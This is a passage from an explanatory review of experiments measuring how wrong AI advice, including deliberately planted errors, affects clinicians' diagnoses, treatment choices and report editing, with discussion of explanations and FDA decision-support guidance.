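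### Whether committing first protects

Participants in all of these experiments gave a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, yet the share of right answers they lost varied widely.

| Experiment | Wrong advice | Possible answers | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groh and colleagues: dermatologists | Real errors and random diseases | Free text | About 4% |
| Groh and colleagues: primary-care physicians | Real errors and random diseases | Free text | About 9% |
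| Tschandl and colleagues | Random switches | Seven | About 10% |
| Maron and colleagues | Real errors | Two | 39% |
| Wies and colleagues | Real errors | Two | 44% |
| Micocci and colleagues | Planted errors | Seven | About 52% |

Figures marked "about" are rough estimates based on net falls in accuracy. In the 2026 study of an AI assistant that cites its sources, physicians gave up about a third of their correct answers.

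Some of this variation may be due to how plausible the wrong advice was. If melanoma and mole are the only options, an AI that contradicts a dermatologist must give a diagnosis the dermatologist has already considered. A disease chosen at random is easier to dismiss. But the experiments also differed in their participants, displays and instructions.

Making a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer does not fully protect clinicians from wrong advice. It may protect them partly, but these experiments had no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first. Measuring the effect requires randomizing whether clinicians make a diagnosis before or after they see the AI's answer.

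Even if committing first makes clinicians harder to mislead, it could lower their accuracy by making them ignore good advice as well. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give a formula that shows the trade-off:

$$\text{Accuracy with AI} = pq + p(1-q)(1-w) + (1-p)qr$$

Here *p* is the clinician's unaided accuracy and *q* is the AI's. When the AI contradicts the clinician, the clinician follows a share *r* of its right advice and a share *w* of its wrong advice. The formula assumes that the clinician and the AI err independently, and that the clinician never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

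The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study were 65% accurate alone, and the AI was 82% accurate. When the AI contradicted their first diagnosis, they followed its advice 46% of the time if it was right (*r*) and 39% of the time if it was wrong (*w*). The formula then gives an overall accuracy of 73.6%, the same as Maron and colleagues measured. If both rates had been half as high, the dermatologists would have abandoned fewer correct diagnoses, but their overall accuracy would have been only 69.3%. At these accuracies, if *r* falls, *w* has to fall by about two and a half times as many percentage points to keep overall accuracy the same.

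Berger and colleagues found this kind of stubbornness in ten data sets, four of them medical, including two on skin cancer. People who answered before seeing the AI's advice kept a right answer 80% of the time when the AI was wrong, but corrected a wrong answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right.

As an alternative, Berger and colleagues propose that the clinician and the AI answer independently, and that a second person who has not seen the AI's answer decides when they disagree. In simulations using the same data sets, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, but about 12 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer only 47% of the time, because cases that mislead an AI are often hard for people too.

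## Wrong advice on diagnosis and treatment in written and simulated cases

Doctors often make decisions without an image, using a patient's history or a bedside examination. Many of these decisions concern treatment, where several choices may be reasonable. No laboratory result can then show who was right, so researchers have to score clinicians against the opinion of a panel of specialists.

### A list that lacks the right diagnosis

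*Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians* (Harada, Katsukura and colleagues, 2021) gives the main results of the Japanese experiment with 16 vignettes. The patient histories and lists of possible diagnoses came from an automated system that had questioned real patients before they saw a doctor. Half of the lists lacked the correct diagnosis.

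The 22 participants were five interns, eight residents and nine senior physicians. They read each history with the patient's vital signs and had two minutes to write up to three diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among them. Half the physicians also saw the AI's list.

| Vignettes | Accuracy of physicians who saw the list | Accuracy of physicians who did not |
|---|---|---|
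| List contained the right diagnosis | 84.1% | 72.7% |
| List lacked the right diagnosis | 30.7% | 38.6% |
| All 16 | 57.4% | 56.3% |

Physicians who saw the AI's list of diagnoses were 53 points less accurate when it lacked the right diagnosis than when it included it. Most of that gap exists because the AI failed on harder cases, since physicians who never saw the list were also 34 points less accurate on the same vignettes. The other 19 points combine an 11-point gain from lists that included the right diagnosis with an 8-point loss from lists that lacked it. Chance could explain either difference. With only 88 answers in each group, the results are compatible with an effect between a 22-point loss and a 6-point gain when the list lacked the right diagnosis.

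There is firmer evidence that the list influenced what the physicians wrote. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, a later analysis of the same data, found that 70.2% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list appeared on it, compared with 55.1% for physicians without it. Even when every diagnosis on the list was wrong, 56% of the diagnoses written by physicians with the list appeared on it, about 15 percentage points more than for physicians without it.

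The scoring may help explain why this influence lowered accuracy so little. The list affected the physicians' second and third diagnoses more than their first, and replacing a third diagnosis lowers accuracy only if that diagnosis was correct.

Most residents and senior physicians reported thinking of their own diagnoses before checking the list, while most interns read the list first. In 25% of the interns' cases, every diagnosis they wrote was a wrong one from the list, compared with 12.5% for residents and 9.4% for senior physicians. However, only three interns saw the list, and they might have written some of the same diagnoses without it.

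### Referrals for skin lesions

Micocci and colleagues asked general practitioners to diagnose each skin lesion and say how they would manage it. Wrong AI advice harmed management plans slightly more than diagnoses. Plans got worse both for the harmless lesion that the AI labelled malignant and for the malignant one that it labelled harmless. British guidelines recommend an urgent referral when the chance of cancer is at least 3%, so a doctor who accepted the falsely reassuring diagnosis could still have referred the patient as a precaution.

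The practitioners' diagnostic accuracy across all ten lesions, including the two with wrong advice, still rose from about 57% to 64% with the AI. Correct advice raised accuracy from 73.6% to 86.8% on five everyday lesions and from 37.5% to 54% on three that were hard to interpret. Most of the practitioners had been in practice for less than five years, and 70% had not used a dermatoscope in the past year, so they may have had little experience to weigh against the AI's opinion.

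### Choosing an antidepressant

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) tested only treatment decisions in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*. They recruited 220 American clinicians who prescribe antidepressants, 195 of them psychiatrists, and showed each one 17 scenarios about patients with depression. Five scenarios came without advice. In the other 12, a simulated AI recommended a drug, and four of its recommendations were wrong.

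Five specialists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as 0 (worst choice), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). The wrong recommendation was always a drug they had rated 0, such as venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure. The AI displayed equally favourable predictions beside right and wrong recommendations, so clinicians could not tell from the predictions which recommendations were wrong.

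The clinicians' average score was 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with right advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered the score by about 16% compared with no advice. Right advice raised it by about half as much, and that gain could be due to chance. Because a third of the recommendations were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out, and the average score with the AI was 0.356. Clinicians would have scored 0.667 if they had always followed the AI.

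These effects are small because the clinicians seldom followed the AI. They could have scored 1 by choosing the recommended drug whenever the AI was right. The researchers had labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians had no chance to build trust in any one model. The screen also listed four reasonable drugs below the wrong one, which gave clinicians who doubted the recommendation an easy alternative.

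Clinicians who said they were more familiar with machine learning followed the AI's advice less often, but they were also slightly less accurate. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar chose the recommended drug 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those with no familiarity. Clinicians were about equally confident with right and wrong advice, and rated the wrong recommendations almost as helpful as the right ones (3.40 and 3.52 out of 5).

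Some recommendations came with an explanation. When the advice was wrong, the average score was 0.298 with no explanation and 0.311 when the explanation was only that the AI had used the patient's diagnostic codes. It was 0.327 when the explanation consisted of rules of thumb for prescribing, and 0.262 when it was a list of four facts from the patient's history that had influenced the AI. Only the 0.262 score was significantly below the unaided score. However, its confidence interval overlaps heavily with that of the score with no explanation, so the experiment does not show that listing the facts made the wrong advice more harmful.

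### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In the experiments with Japanese physicians, general practitioners and psychiatrists, the participants never learned what happened to the patients. Clinicians in practice often do, so they could in principle discover that a system is unreliable. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, with 223 physicians in two experiments from the University of Deusto and two other Spanish universities.

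Each physician saw 60 invented patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had supposedly classed 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity, but sensitivity was the same in both groups. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered.

In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered either way, so the drug had no effect. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the correct rating to be the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

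| | "High sensitivity" patients | "Low sensitivity" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: effectiveness rating (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: effectiveness rating (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' choices about which patients to treat helped hide the error. At these treatment rates, about 65% of the "high sensitivity" patients and 48% of the "low sensitivity" patients recovered, because more of the first group received the drug. Anyone who compared those totals would have thought the AI was right. To find the error, physicians had to compare only the patients they had treated, who recovered equally often in both groups. If they had treated the "low sensitivity" patients as often as the others, about five more of those 30 patients would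 have recovered.

In the second experiment, 70% of each group recovered whatever the physicians did, so the totals were not misleading. Yet the ratings for the two groups differed by about 20 points. Physicians may have counted successes instead of comparing rates. The average physician treated twice as many patients in the "high sensitivity" group as in the other, and so would have seen about 16 treated patients recover in that group and only about eight in the other.

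The AI may not have caused the belief that a useless drug worked. In both experiments, the average rating for "high sensitivity" patients was close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Physicians who ignored the untreated patients would give about that rating with or without an AI. Vinas and colleagues note that people commonly see a useless treatment as effective when most patients recover anyway. The AI's influence appears in the difference between the ratings for the two patient groups, since treated patients in both recovered at the same rate.

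Failing to learn from outcomes is a different problem from accepting one wrong answer. A doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may be reasonably trusting a system that is usually right, and the mistake affects one patient. In the Deusto experiments, the AI's record was poor and the physicians could see it. The mistake affected half of their patients, and acting on it reduced the evidence that could have corrected it. Reviewing each case carefully would not have revealed the error, because a single recovery or failure cannot disprove a claim about probabilities. Someone has to count outcomes across many patients to find it.

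The physicians had some reason to defer. They knew nothing about the patients except the AI's classification, and they had no knowledge of the disease or the drug. The instructions did not state whether anyone had tested the AI, and Vinas and colleagues think many participants probably assumed it was validated. The researchers accept that this may have been sensible deference rather than bias, but argue that the ratings should at least have reflected the outcomes. The study also did not test classifications from a human source for comparison. The team had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public without describing the classification as AI-based, so the problem may not be specific to AI.

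In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 vignettes, each with an AI recommendation. Eleven of the recommendations were deliberately wrong. After each vignette, participants learned whether the recommendation had been right and gained or lost points accordingly. They accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. Overall, they made the correct choice about 66% of the time, compared with 48% if they had accepted every recommendation.

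Participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations even before the feedback, but often accepted them anyway. They could learn from the feedback that the AI was wrong about half the time, but not how to recognize its next error, because every vignette described a new patient. In the Deusto experiments the same error recurred, so the physicians could learn to recognize it.

### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

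Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can collapse. Intensive-care doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). A serious overdose or underdose of either can be fatal, but there is no agreed best dose for each patient.

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care doctors in a mock ward at Imperial College London, with a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients, prescribed doses of two drugs for the next hour, and then saw recommended doses that the researchers had invented and presented as an AI's. Four recommendations were safe and two were extreme overdoses or underdoses, such as a sharp increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected,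 leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The doctors could then revise their prescriptions. They also said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

The paper's summary gives a higher figure for unsafe recommendations, 92%, because it also counts cases where the doctor did not stop the dose but asked for a senior or second opinion. The 29% for safe recommendations does not include such requests, so 83% is the fairer comparison. Doctors asked for another opinion in 40% of cases before seeing any recommendation and in 57% after unsafe advice, so the AI's error did not prompt all of the requests. In about six of the 76 encounters with unsafe advice, the doctor neither stopped the dose nor asked for another opinion.

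Junior doctors asked for another opinion more often than senior doctors (70% compared with 28%), but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they stopped unsafe advice. Each doctor had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse made three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, gave in and allowed a dose they had wanted to stop.

Doctors who reject advice may still move towards it. After unsafe advice, the doctors changed their vasopressor doses by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. They changed their fluid doses less after unsafe advice (40 millilitres an hour) than after safe advice (80). Festor and colleagues also measured how far doctors moved as a fraction of the gap between their first dose and the AI's, and found no significant difference between safe and unsafe advice. The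 doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to be those who asked for help.

### Where the intensive-care doctors looked

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed eye-tracking data from 19 of the doctors, those whose data were usable. They fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times when its advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. The screen also showed four explanations, including the patient data that had most influenced the AI and the predicted effect on the risk of death. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice. This difference was not significant, but the sample was too small to rule out a real one.

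The doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor significantly more after unsafe advice either. They had just examined the patient and chosen their own doses, so a recommendation far from those doses would stand out without further checking.

The simulation was a poor test of whether explanations expose errors, because Nagendran and colleagues showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe versions of each case, a limitation they acknowledge. They also found no link between how useful doctors thought an explanation was and how much they looked at it. An earlier experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), had no planted errors. Doses shown with a list of the patient data that most influenced the AI changed prescriptions no more than doses shown alone.

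### Dangerous errors and plausible ones

The researchers designed the unsafe doses to look inappropriate to most intensive-care doctors, and they warn that this may have inflated the share that doctors stopped. The simulation therefore shows that these doctors usually block an extreme dose just after choosing a dose themselves, but not how they would respond to a moderately wrong one.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious errors on 228 American critical-care physicians, using advice from a real model. In the records of 6,928 patients, following the model was associated with better outcomes overall than the original doctors' decisions, but this advantage disappeared in some kinds of complex case. The researchers therefore used six complex cases, each with 14 to 16 possible combinations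 of fluids and vasopressors. Five specialists rated every combination, and those with the top rating counted as optimal.

Physicians who saw the model's single recommended treatment chose an optimal one in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI, a difference that could be due to chance. They did better than if they had always followed the recommendation, which would have made only 31.8% of their choices optimal. But seeing the recommendation still made them more likely to choose it. They chose that exact treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians who had not seen it, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor.

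Many of the others adapted the advice. When it was poor, 38.8% chose a treatment one step away from it, for example by accepting the recommended fluids and adjusting the vasopressor. Without AI, 25.5% chose those treatments, a difference that was not quite significant. The neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away, so moving part of the way towards poor advice worked well in these cases. It could still be dangerous if the advice were an extreme overdose.

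Another group of physicians saw treatments that the AI advised them to avoid. When the warnings were poor, these physicians chose those treatments only 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% for physicians without AI, so a plausible warning can steer doctors away from a good treatment.

Together, the sepsis experiments suggest that doctors catch obviously dangerous errors more often than plausible ones, but they used different cases and asked different questions. Stopping a machine from giving a dose differs from choosing a treatment, and a doctor who refuses to let a machine give a dose might still be influenced by that dose when prescribing. A proper test would give doctors slightly, moderately and extremely wrong advice on the same patients.

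The size of an error matters less than whether the clinician can recognize it. In the chest X-ray data that Yu and colleagues analysed, the AI's largest errors did the most harm. A radiologist can tell that a probability is 80 points off only if they can already see what the image shows, but an intensive-care doctor can recognize a dangerous dose from the number and the patient's blood pressure. Having such information is not always enough. The antidepressant scenarios included the medical condition that made the recommended drug a poor choice, and the clinicians' scores still fell.

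## Errors written into chatbot advice and AI drafts

An intensive-care doctor can recognize a dangerous dose from a single number. A chatbot's advice usually runs to several paragraphs, which take longer to check. They may contain a diagnosis, the findings for and against it, some alternatives and the next tests to order, and any of these can be wrong while the rest are right.

A chatbot's advice can reach the wrong conclusion even when every statement a doctor could check against the patient's notes is true. For example, a young woman with sudden pain low on the right side of her abdomen might have ovarian torsion, a twisted ovary that may lose its blood supply. The chatbot might correctly list her vomiting and tenderness and note that both are common in appendicitis. Its only mistake would be to conclude that she has appendicitis and recommend treating her for it.

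Checking only part of chatbot advice that contains an error can make the advice more convincing. Suppose one of ten statements is wrong and a doctor checks three at random. There is a 70% chance that all three are correct, which would make the chatbot seem reliable.

Written advice may also lack the low probability that can alert clinicians to a possible error. In the melanoma experiment by Maron and colleagues, the AI's stated confidence was much lower when it was wrong. But Maximin Lange, a researcher interviewed in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), saw language models give fluent recommendations, with the same confidence scores, for textbook cases and for patients unlike any in their training data. Lange thinks disagreeing with such advice takes considerable mental effort, especially on a busy shift.

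Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that had tested this directly. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a later dermatology experiment in which wrong advice with fluent explanations misled laypeople, while physicians' accuracy held steady. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomized study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well on its own.

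### ChatGPT's advice with errors in three of six cases

The main trial of errors in chatbot advice is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, later published in NEJM AI. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians from several institutions in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered writing prompts and critically evaluating the output.

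The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes, in person or by video call. They could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and conventional resources, but did not have to. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, which summarizes research for doctors.

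Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. The trial's registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), sets out the scoring. Participants named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, a top diagnosis and up to three next steps, and they could earn points for each part. The preprint gives these results:

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
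|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Accuracy of top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The intervals may be too narrow. They are about as wide as they would be if all 264 answers were independent, but each physician gave six of them.

All of these scores are averages over the six vignettes, including the three for which both groups received sound advice. The abstract gives no separate results for the three altered vignettes. If the errors affected only those three, the drop there was about twice as large, at roughly 28 points for the reasoning score and 37 points for the top diagnosis. If physicians who did not consult ChatGPT were also unaffected, the reasoning score of those who did fell by about 40 points on the altered vignettes. But physicians who noticed an error may have stopped trusting the sound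 advice too, which would have lowered their scores on the unaltered vignettes. Doubling the average drop would then overstate the errors' effect on the altered ones.

Scores varied more in the group that received errors, with a standard deviation of 30.5 points compared with 19.7. Mixing good and bad advice would explain only part of the difference. Physicians probably lost most of their points in some of the altered cases and few in others.

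### Losing good advice and following bad advice

The trial offered AI advice to every physician, so even those who spotted an error and ignored it could have scored lower than those who received good advice.

An earlier trial in Pakistan suggests how large that effect could be. Managed Healthcare Executive reports that 58 physicians reviewed six vignettes and scored an average of 42.6% with conventional resources alone and 71.4% when they also had a language model. If good advice would likewise have raised the scores of physicians in Qazi's trial by about 29 points, losing it on half of the cases would have lowered their average by about 14 points, even if they hadn't believed any of the errors. That drop would be as large as the adjusted difference in Qazi's trial.

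This calculation is only a warning, because the two trials probably differed in their cases, their scoring or how people used the AI. Physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% in one trial, while physicians with a language model scored 71.4% in the other. It is also hard to believe that no physician was misled. But Qazi and colleagues conclude that the errors lowered performance by inducing automation bias, and comparing their two groups cannot show how much of the drop came from that bias.

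The trial also cannot show whether the 20-hour course helped, since everyone took it, but the course did not prevent a substantial drop.

GPT-4o has since been superseded. A better model would make similar errors rarer in practice, but it would not have removed these, because the researchers wrote them. A similar trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used ChatGPT-5.1. It gave 72 AI-trained physicians six vignettes, three of them with deliberate errors in the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Evidently, physicians using the newer model without these additions lost points that a warning could have saved, although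 some of the gain may have come from green lights beside good advice.

### The same information from a colleague, a test or an AI

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that any inaccurate information would impair reasoning as the wrong advice did in Qazi's trial. On their view, the physicians would have done just as badly if the same advice had come from a colleague, so there is no reason to call the problem automation bias.

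Testing this requires giving people the same advice under different labels. Gaube and colleagues did this with X-rays and found that labelling the advice as AI or human made no significant difference to accuracy. A follow-up, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, used both labels again but gave only correct advice. Physicians rated the advice more highly when they believed it came from an AI, and they were most accurate when AI-labelled advice came with marks on the image. The label can therefore matter, but because the follow-up included no wrong advice, it cannot show whether an AI label makes errors more persuasive.

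Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, compared an AI with a familiar test rather than with a person. They gave 372 Danish primary care physicians written cases of suspected urinary tract infection. The physicians estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe antibiotics, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again. Some read that the result came from a urine dipstick, and others that it came from an AI tool. Both had a stated sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 60%.

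Physicians changed their estimates 41% less in response to the AI than to the dipstick, and about a third effectively ignored the AI. At these error rates, a positive result should raise a 50% chance of infection to 67%, while a negative one should lower it to 25%, so a negative result is more informative. The physicians accounted for this with the dipstick but treated the AI's positive and negative results as equally informative. They were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative result from the AI than after one from the dipstick.

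In this experiment, physicians gave information less weight when it was labelled as AI, which would presumably reduce both the harm from wrong advice and the benefit from correct advice. But the AI tool was hypothetical and new to them, while the dipstick was part of their routine, so the result may reflect familiarity more than a general attitude to machines. Doctors who already use chatbots may respond differently. In an American Medical Association survey cited by Managed Healthcare Executive, 81% of physicians reported using AI for tasks such as following the medical literature and writing discharge notes.

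An earlier experiment that Zwaan co-authored did not find that wrong suggestions from people harm reasoning, although they should if any inaccurate information does. Staal, Speelman and colleagues (2022), in *Does a suggested diagnosis in a general practitioners’ referral question impact diagnostic*, gave Dutch medical interns six invented referral letters from general practitioners. Two letters described only the patient's main complaint, two also suggested the right diagnosis, and two suggested a plausible wrong one. The researchers said they were testing how difficult the cases were for use in teaching, and only seven of the 39 interns in the analysis guessed the real purpose.

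| Suggestion in the letter | Average accuracy score | Average number of diagnoses considered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 1.85 |
| Right | 57% | 1.52 |
| Wrong | 51% | 1.42 |

The differences in accuracy could all be due to chance. The numbers of right answers are compatible with accuracy being up to about 18 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, which is well below the rough estimate of a 37-point drop for the altered ChatGPT cases.

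The weaker effect does not mean that people resist human advice better than AI advice, because the referral letters suggested a diagnosis without arguing for it, whereas the chatbot supplied reasoning. The interns also gave few right answers without a suggestion, so a wrong one could not lower their accuracy much. In the ovarian torsion case, where the wrong suggestion was appendicitis, two of 12 interns were right with no suggestion and two of 15 with the wrong one. Staal and colleagues suggest that their participants' inexperience may have made them reason more deliberately and notice information that conflicted with the letter. They also cite earlier studies in which wrong clinical information did lower accuracy, among experienced physicians as well as students.

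A suggestion of either kind made the interns consider fewer diagnoses, even though it did not lower their accuracy. A chatbot may do little to widen the list. Marc Succi of Harvard Medical School and colleagues tested 21 language models on 29 vignettes and found them much better at reaching a final diagnosis than at keeping a broad range of diagnoses under consideration.

The X-ray experiment is the best evidence for Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's view because it kept the wrong advice the same and changed only its supposed source. But that advice was only a short list of findings with a diagnosis. None of these experiments tested whether doctors respond differently to the same wrong paragraphs when they are attributed to a chatbot rather than a colleague. Until one does, Qazi's trial is evidence that doctors perform worse with flawed chatbot advice than with good advice, but not that they defer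 to the chatbot because it is a machine.

The objection is about the cause of the harm, not its size, so it matters mainly for choosing a remedy. If doctors follow bad advice because they overrate AI, teaching them how AI fails should help. If any plausible suggestion would have the same effect, they need better ways of testing all suggestions, including those from colleagues.

### Medical students who changed their diagnoses

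In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) studied 185 second-year medical students who had not yet begun hospital placements. After a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, the students ranked the possible diagnoses for one case. They then used a chatbot, ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much the AI had influenced them.

Accuracy improved for 65 students, worsened for 26 and stayed the same for the other 94. Average accuracy rose significantly, and students who had done worst before using the AI gained the most. Part of that pattern would probably appear on any second attempt, even without AI.

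Students whose accuracy improved and students whose accuracy worsened both rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. Hayden and colleagues conclude that students did not seem able to reliably distinguish helpful influence from harmful influence, which they consider consistent with automation bias. But the ratings measure how much students thought the AI affected them, not whether they thought the effect was good. A student who had just changed an answer after using a chatbot would naturally report an influence, whether or not the change was wise.

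The study's abstract mentions no planted errors, so the 26 students may not have received wrong advice. Some may have misunderstood good advice or abandoned a good ranking on their own. The study also had no group that ranked the diagnoses twice without AI. It therefore shows that 14% of its students gave a worse answer after using a chatbot, but not how often students accept a chatbot's errors.

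### Draft reports on chest scans

AI systems also draft medical documents for clinicians to correct and sign. Unlike wrong advice, which affects the record only if the clinician acts on it, an error in a draft stays there unless the clinician removes it.

Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested this with one qualified radiologist and two radiology residents. Each reported on 20 chest CT scans, ten by editing a simulated AI draft and ten by editing a standard template that described every organ as normal. GPT-4 wrote the drafts from the findings in the original reports. In half of the drafts, the researchers had it insert one to three errors, such as a false finding or the omission of a real one.

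| | Standard template | AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| Final reports | 29 | 30 |
| Median reporting time | 573 seconds | 435 seconds |
| Clinically significant errors per report | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The lower error rate with AI drafts could be due to chance. By a rough calculation, the true effect could be anywhere from 0.45 fewer errors per report to 0.23 more. The study was therefore too small to show that the drafts were safe, although the time savings were statistically significant. Several of its authors work for a2z Radiology AI.

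Acosta and colleagues counted all the clinically significant errors in the final reports but did not separately count the planted errors that remained. Their averages imply about eight clinically significant errors in total across the 30 reports that began as AI drafts. About 15 of those drafts would have contained planted errors, 15 to 45 in all. At most about eight clinically significant planted errors therefore remained, and fewer if some of the eight were the readers' own mistakes. This count excludes any remaining planted errors that the reviewing radiologist considered minor.

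The display may have made some errors easier to catch than others. It highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, whether correct or not, so an invented finding stood out. If the draft omitted a real finding, the reader saw only the usual sentence saying that the organ was normal, which was not highlighted. The standard template contained the same sentence, but readers knew that it wasn't based on the scan, whereas in an AI draft they could assume that it was.

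Omissions are also a problem in AI drafts of consultation notes. *For the record*, a review of systems that listen to consultations and write them up, says that omissions may be especially hard to spot because the clinician has to recognize what is absent. In one study it covers, however, human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Those errors came from the system itself and were not planted.

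### Radiologists whose only task was to find errors

In *RadMatch* (2026), which describes a benchmark for evaluating radiology reports, four qualified radiologists only had to find errors, whereas the readers in the chest-scan study also had to finish a report. The researchers inserted up to seven errors into each report. Two radiologists read each one without knowing how many errors it contained.

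| Errors inserted in the report | Errors recorded per reading |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 or 2 | 1.3 |
| 3 or 4 | 2.7 |
| 5 to 7 | 4.2 |

The radiologists raised very few false alarms about the unaltered reports, but they missed some of the errors planted in the others. Even if every error they recorded was planted, they found at most 90% of the planted errors in reports with three or four, and at most 84% in reports with five to seven. A radiologist who signs drafts in ordinary work has less time to search and less reason to expect mistakes.

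The researchers had intended every error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings to be insignificant, often because they were harmless. A count of only clinically significant errors, like the one in the chest-scan study, could therefore miss many planted errors that remain in a signed report.

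## Whether explanations help clinicians catch the error

When an AI reaches a wrong answer for a bad reason, a clinician who sees the reason might reject the answer. Suppose a system reports pneumonia and displays a heat map, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray most influenced its output. Pneumonia affects the lungs, so if the brightest area is the collarbone, a doctor has reason to ignore the report, even if the lungs are hard to read.

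An explanation can help clinicians catch a wrong answer only if it reflects what actually produced the answer and they can recognize a bad reason. Wrong answers also have to come with worse reasons than right ones. But an AI that mistakes a harmless shadow in the lung for pneumonia will highlight the shadow, which is a sensible place to look, so the highlight doesn't reveal the error.

### What the FDA expects clinicians to be able to review

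American law gives developers an incentive to show how their software reaches its recommendations. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One of the four conditions for exemption is that developers intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

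The FDA's guidance on these conditions is *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The FDA issued the current version on 29 January 2026. That version replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced guidance from 2022, according to a law firm's summary, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

The FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language how the software produces its recommendations, what data they used to build it and how well it performed in tests. The output should include relevant facts about the patient and flag any missing or unexpected data. The agency also warns against overloading clinicians with information.

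Its interpretation draws on automation bias, which it expects to be worse in urgent situations, when clinicians have no time to consider other information. Software for time-critical decisions therefore fails the condition, however good its explanations are. The National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

The guidance is not binding. Software that analyses medical images remains a device whatever explanation it gives, so experiments with heat maps on X-rays test the idea behind the condition on software that could not qualify under it. An assistant that answers written questions and cites clinical guidelines is closer to the kind that could. The FDA adds that some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the condition, but it sets no minimum for the share of errors clinicians should catch.

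### Heat maps from deliberately biased models

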